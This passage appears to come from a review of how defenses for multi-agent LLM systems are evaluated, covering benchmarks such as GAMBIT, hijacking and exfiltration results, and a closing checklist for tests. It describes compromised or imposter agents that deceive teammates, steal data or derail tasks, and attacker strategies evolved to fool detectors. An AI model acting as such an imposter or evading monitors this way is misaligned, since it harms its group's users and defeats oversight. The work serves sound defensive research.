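| MetaGPT, G-Safeguard | 31.1 | 46.4 | 92.9 | 42.9 |
| MetaGPT, ACI-Sentinel | 44.4 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 9.8 |

G-Safeguard reduced hijacking and exfiltration but not disruption, which became more successful in MetaGPT. An and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard's design assumes agents with identical profiles and a majority vote. Each agent in MetaGPT does a different job, so cutting off the one that writes the code stops the group from finishing its task, which is the goal of a disruption attack.

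Sandwich, a defense that repeats the user's task to the agent, worked very well against two of the attackers' aims in MetaGPT but made exfiltration more successful in both systems. Testing only one kind of attack could therefore have made it look either excellent or harmful.

ACI-Sentinel trims each agent's state after every step to what the task requires. It had the best results against hijacking and exfiltration, but An and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark, so other researchers may find weaker results. In AgentVerse, a third system, the defense raised the success rate of disruption attacks from 60 to 74 percent.

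A low attack success rate (ASR) can also mean that a group barely works. CAMEL had a hijacking ASR of zero on medical questions, but it answered only 7 percent of them correctly without an attack. The most dangerous member to compromise also varied with the type of attack. In CAMEL with GPT-4o, the greatest risk of hijacking came from a compromised critic, the greatest risk of disruption from the agent that specifies the task, and the greatest risk of exfiltration from the assistant. A test that always compromises the same agent, or picks one at random, can miss the worst case.

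### Attackers that adapt

Real attackers can change their approach when a defense stops them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested single models with 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's earlier replies before it tries again. When only the attacker's first turn counted, the attack success rate was 0 to 1 percent, so a test that ended there would have rated the defenders as almost perfectly safe. For groups of agents, Zhang and colleagues found that embedding-based detectors are much less effective against stronger attackers.

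GAMBIT tests whether detectors can catch an imposter that adapts to them within a group of agents. Four Gemini 3.1 Pro agents choose a chess move by discussion and vote, and one of them may be an imposter that argues for a weak move. A search program improved the imposters' strategies over many rounds, testing them against detectors trained on earlier strategies. A simple classifier based on word pairs had an F1 score of 0.99 on the first 178 strategies and 0.02 on the next 62.

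Le Mercier and colleagues trained a small language model to recognize imposters and to adjust quickly to new strategies. Its F1 score on the 62 later strategies was 0.62. Seeing 20 labelled examples of a new strategy raised its score on that strategy by an average of 0.19, though the score rose for only 43 of the 62. Someone must already have caught the new attacker several times to supply these examples.

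Harm is easy to measure in chess because a chess engine can score every position. The next table shows the median final score, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), over 20 games. A single agent scored 0.

| Defense | No imposter | Evolved imposter |
|---|---|---|
| None | +198 | −284.5 |
| Every agent gets a warning that one of them may be an imposter | +46.5 | +145 |
| The agents see the detector's estimates before they vote | +93 | +30.5 |
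| The detector silently expels suspects | – | +262 |

Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that agents should not look for imposters themselves. Their results support this only where imposters are rare. The warning reduced performance by about 150 centipawns when there was no imposter but improved it by about 430 when there was an evolved one. If these medians are a fair guide to averages, the warning helps overall when more than about a quarter of games have an imposter.

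The detector's estimates harmed teams without an imposter, even though the estimates were nearly always correct. When an agent preferred the best move but disagreed with the majority, it gave in 31 percent of the time without the estimates and 85 percent with them. Many agents apparently assumed that teammates reported to be honest were also right.

Expulsion had the best result, and it removed an honest agent in only one of the games. But the comparison is not quite even, because the same agent was the imposter throughout each expulsion game, while in the other games the role moved to a random agent every turn. A fixed imposter is easier to remove permanently. The main experiments also did not test expulsion in teams without an imposter, where every expulsion would be a mistake. The detector rarely suspected anyone in such teams, so mistakes might be uncommon.

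### The cost to honest work

A defense can lower a group's performance even when nobody attacks the group. This trade-off between robustness and collaboration is known as the multi-agent security tax, and Hagag and colleagues credit Peigné and colleagues (2025) with quantifying it. Later measurements suggest that the tax depends heavily on the task.

When there is no attack, defenses appear to have little effect on quiz accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard under these conditions with three models on three sets of questions. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +5 percentage points, and the average change was close to zero. But in programming tests by An and colleagues, G-Safeguard lowered the share of harmless tasks solved by 13 to 27 points, depending on the system. Quizzes, the usual experiment, therefore probably understate how much a defense reduces performance on harmless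 tasks.

A defense does not always make agents less useful. Hagag and colleagues compared a single GPT-4o agent with a star arrangement in which the coordinator approved each browser action separately. Both completed 92.9 percent of harmless browser tasks, but the star completed only 3 percent of harmful ones, versus 10 percent for the single agent. On programming tasks, the same arrangement completed more harmless tasks than the single agent (70 versus 58 percent) but also more harmful ones (25 versus 9 percent).

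A test cannot measure how much a defense reduces performance on harmless tasks if the agents complete almost none of those tasks without it. On desktop tasks, the single agent completed 2 percent of the harmless tasks and the groups arranged in a star completed none, so a defense that impairs performance would have appeared to have no effect.

Defenses can also require more computing. In GAMBIT, warned agents wrote 57 percent more reasoning text per turn, and Self-Anchored Consensus needed 13 times as many model calls as a plain vote. A fair comparison would let the undefended group use the extra computing too, perhaps for more voters or a stronger model, but few tests do this.

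### What a convincing test would report

A test that avoids these problems would report the following:

1. **The attack.** Which agents the attacker controls, what it can change, and whether the defense knows the number of attackers. The test should include the most damaging position.
2. **The ASR.** The unit, the event counted, and the rate without the defense. If agents can act on the world, the report should also give the share of runs in which any of them did something harmful.
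3. **Clean runs.** Accuracy on harmless tasks and the share of honest agents flagged, from runs without an attacker. An operator can then calculate how many alarms would be right at the rate of attacks they expect.
4. **Equal computing cost.** Results for a single agent and for an undefended group, each with the same budget as the defended group.
5. **Unseen attacks.** Results for kinds of attack that the developers did not use in training or tuning, and for an attacker that knows the defense and adjusts to it.
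6. **Different groups.** At least one system in which agents have separate jobs, and one in which members join or leave during the run.
7. **Recovery.** Which false entries, files and permissions remain after the defense has acted, how long the repair takes, and whether the group then completes the original task correctly.
8. **Uncertainty.** The number of independent runs and a range for each result. Hundreds of messages from ten runs are still only ten runs.
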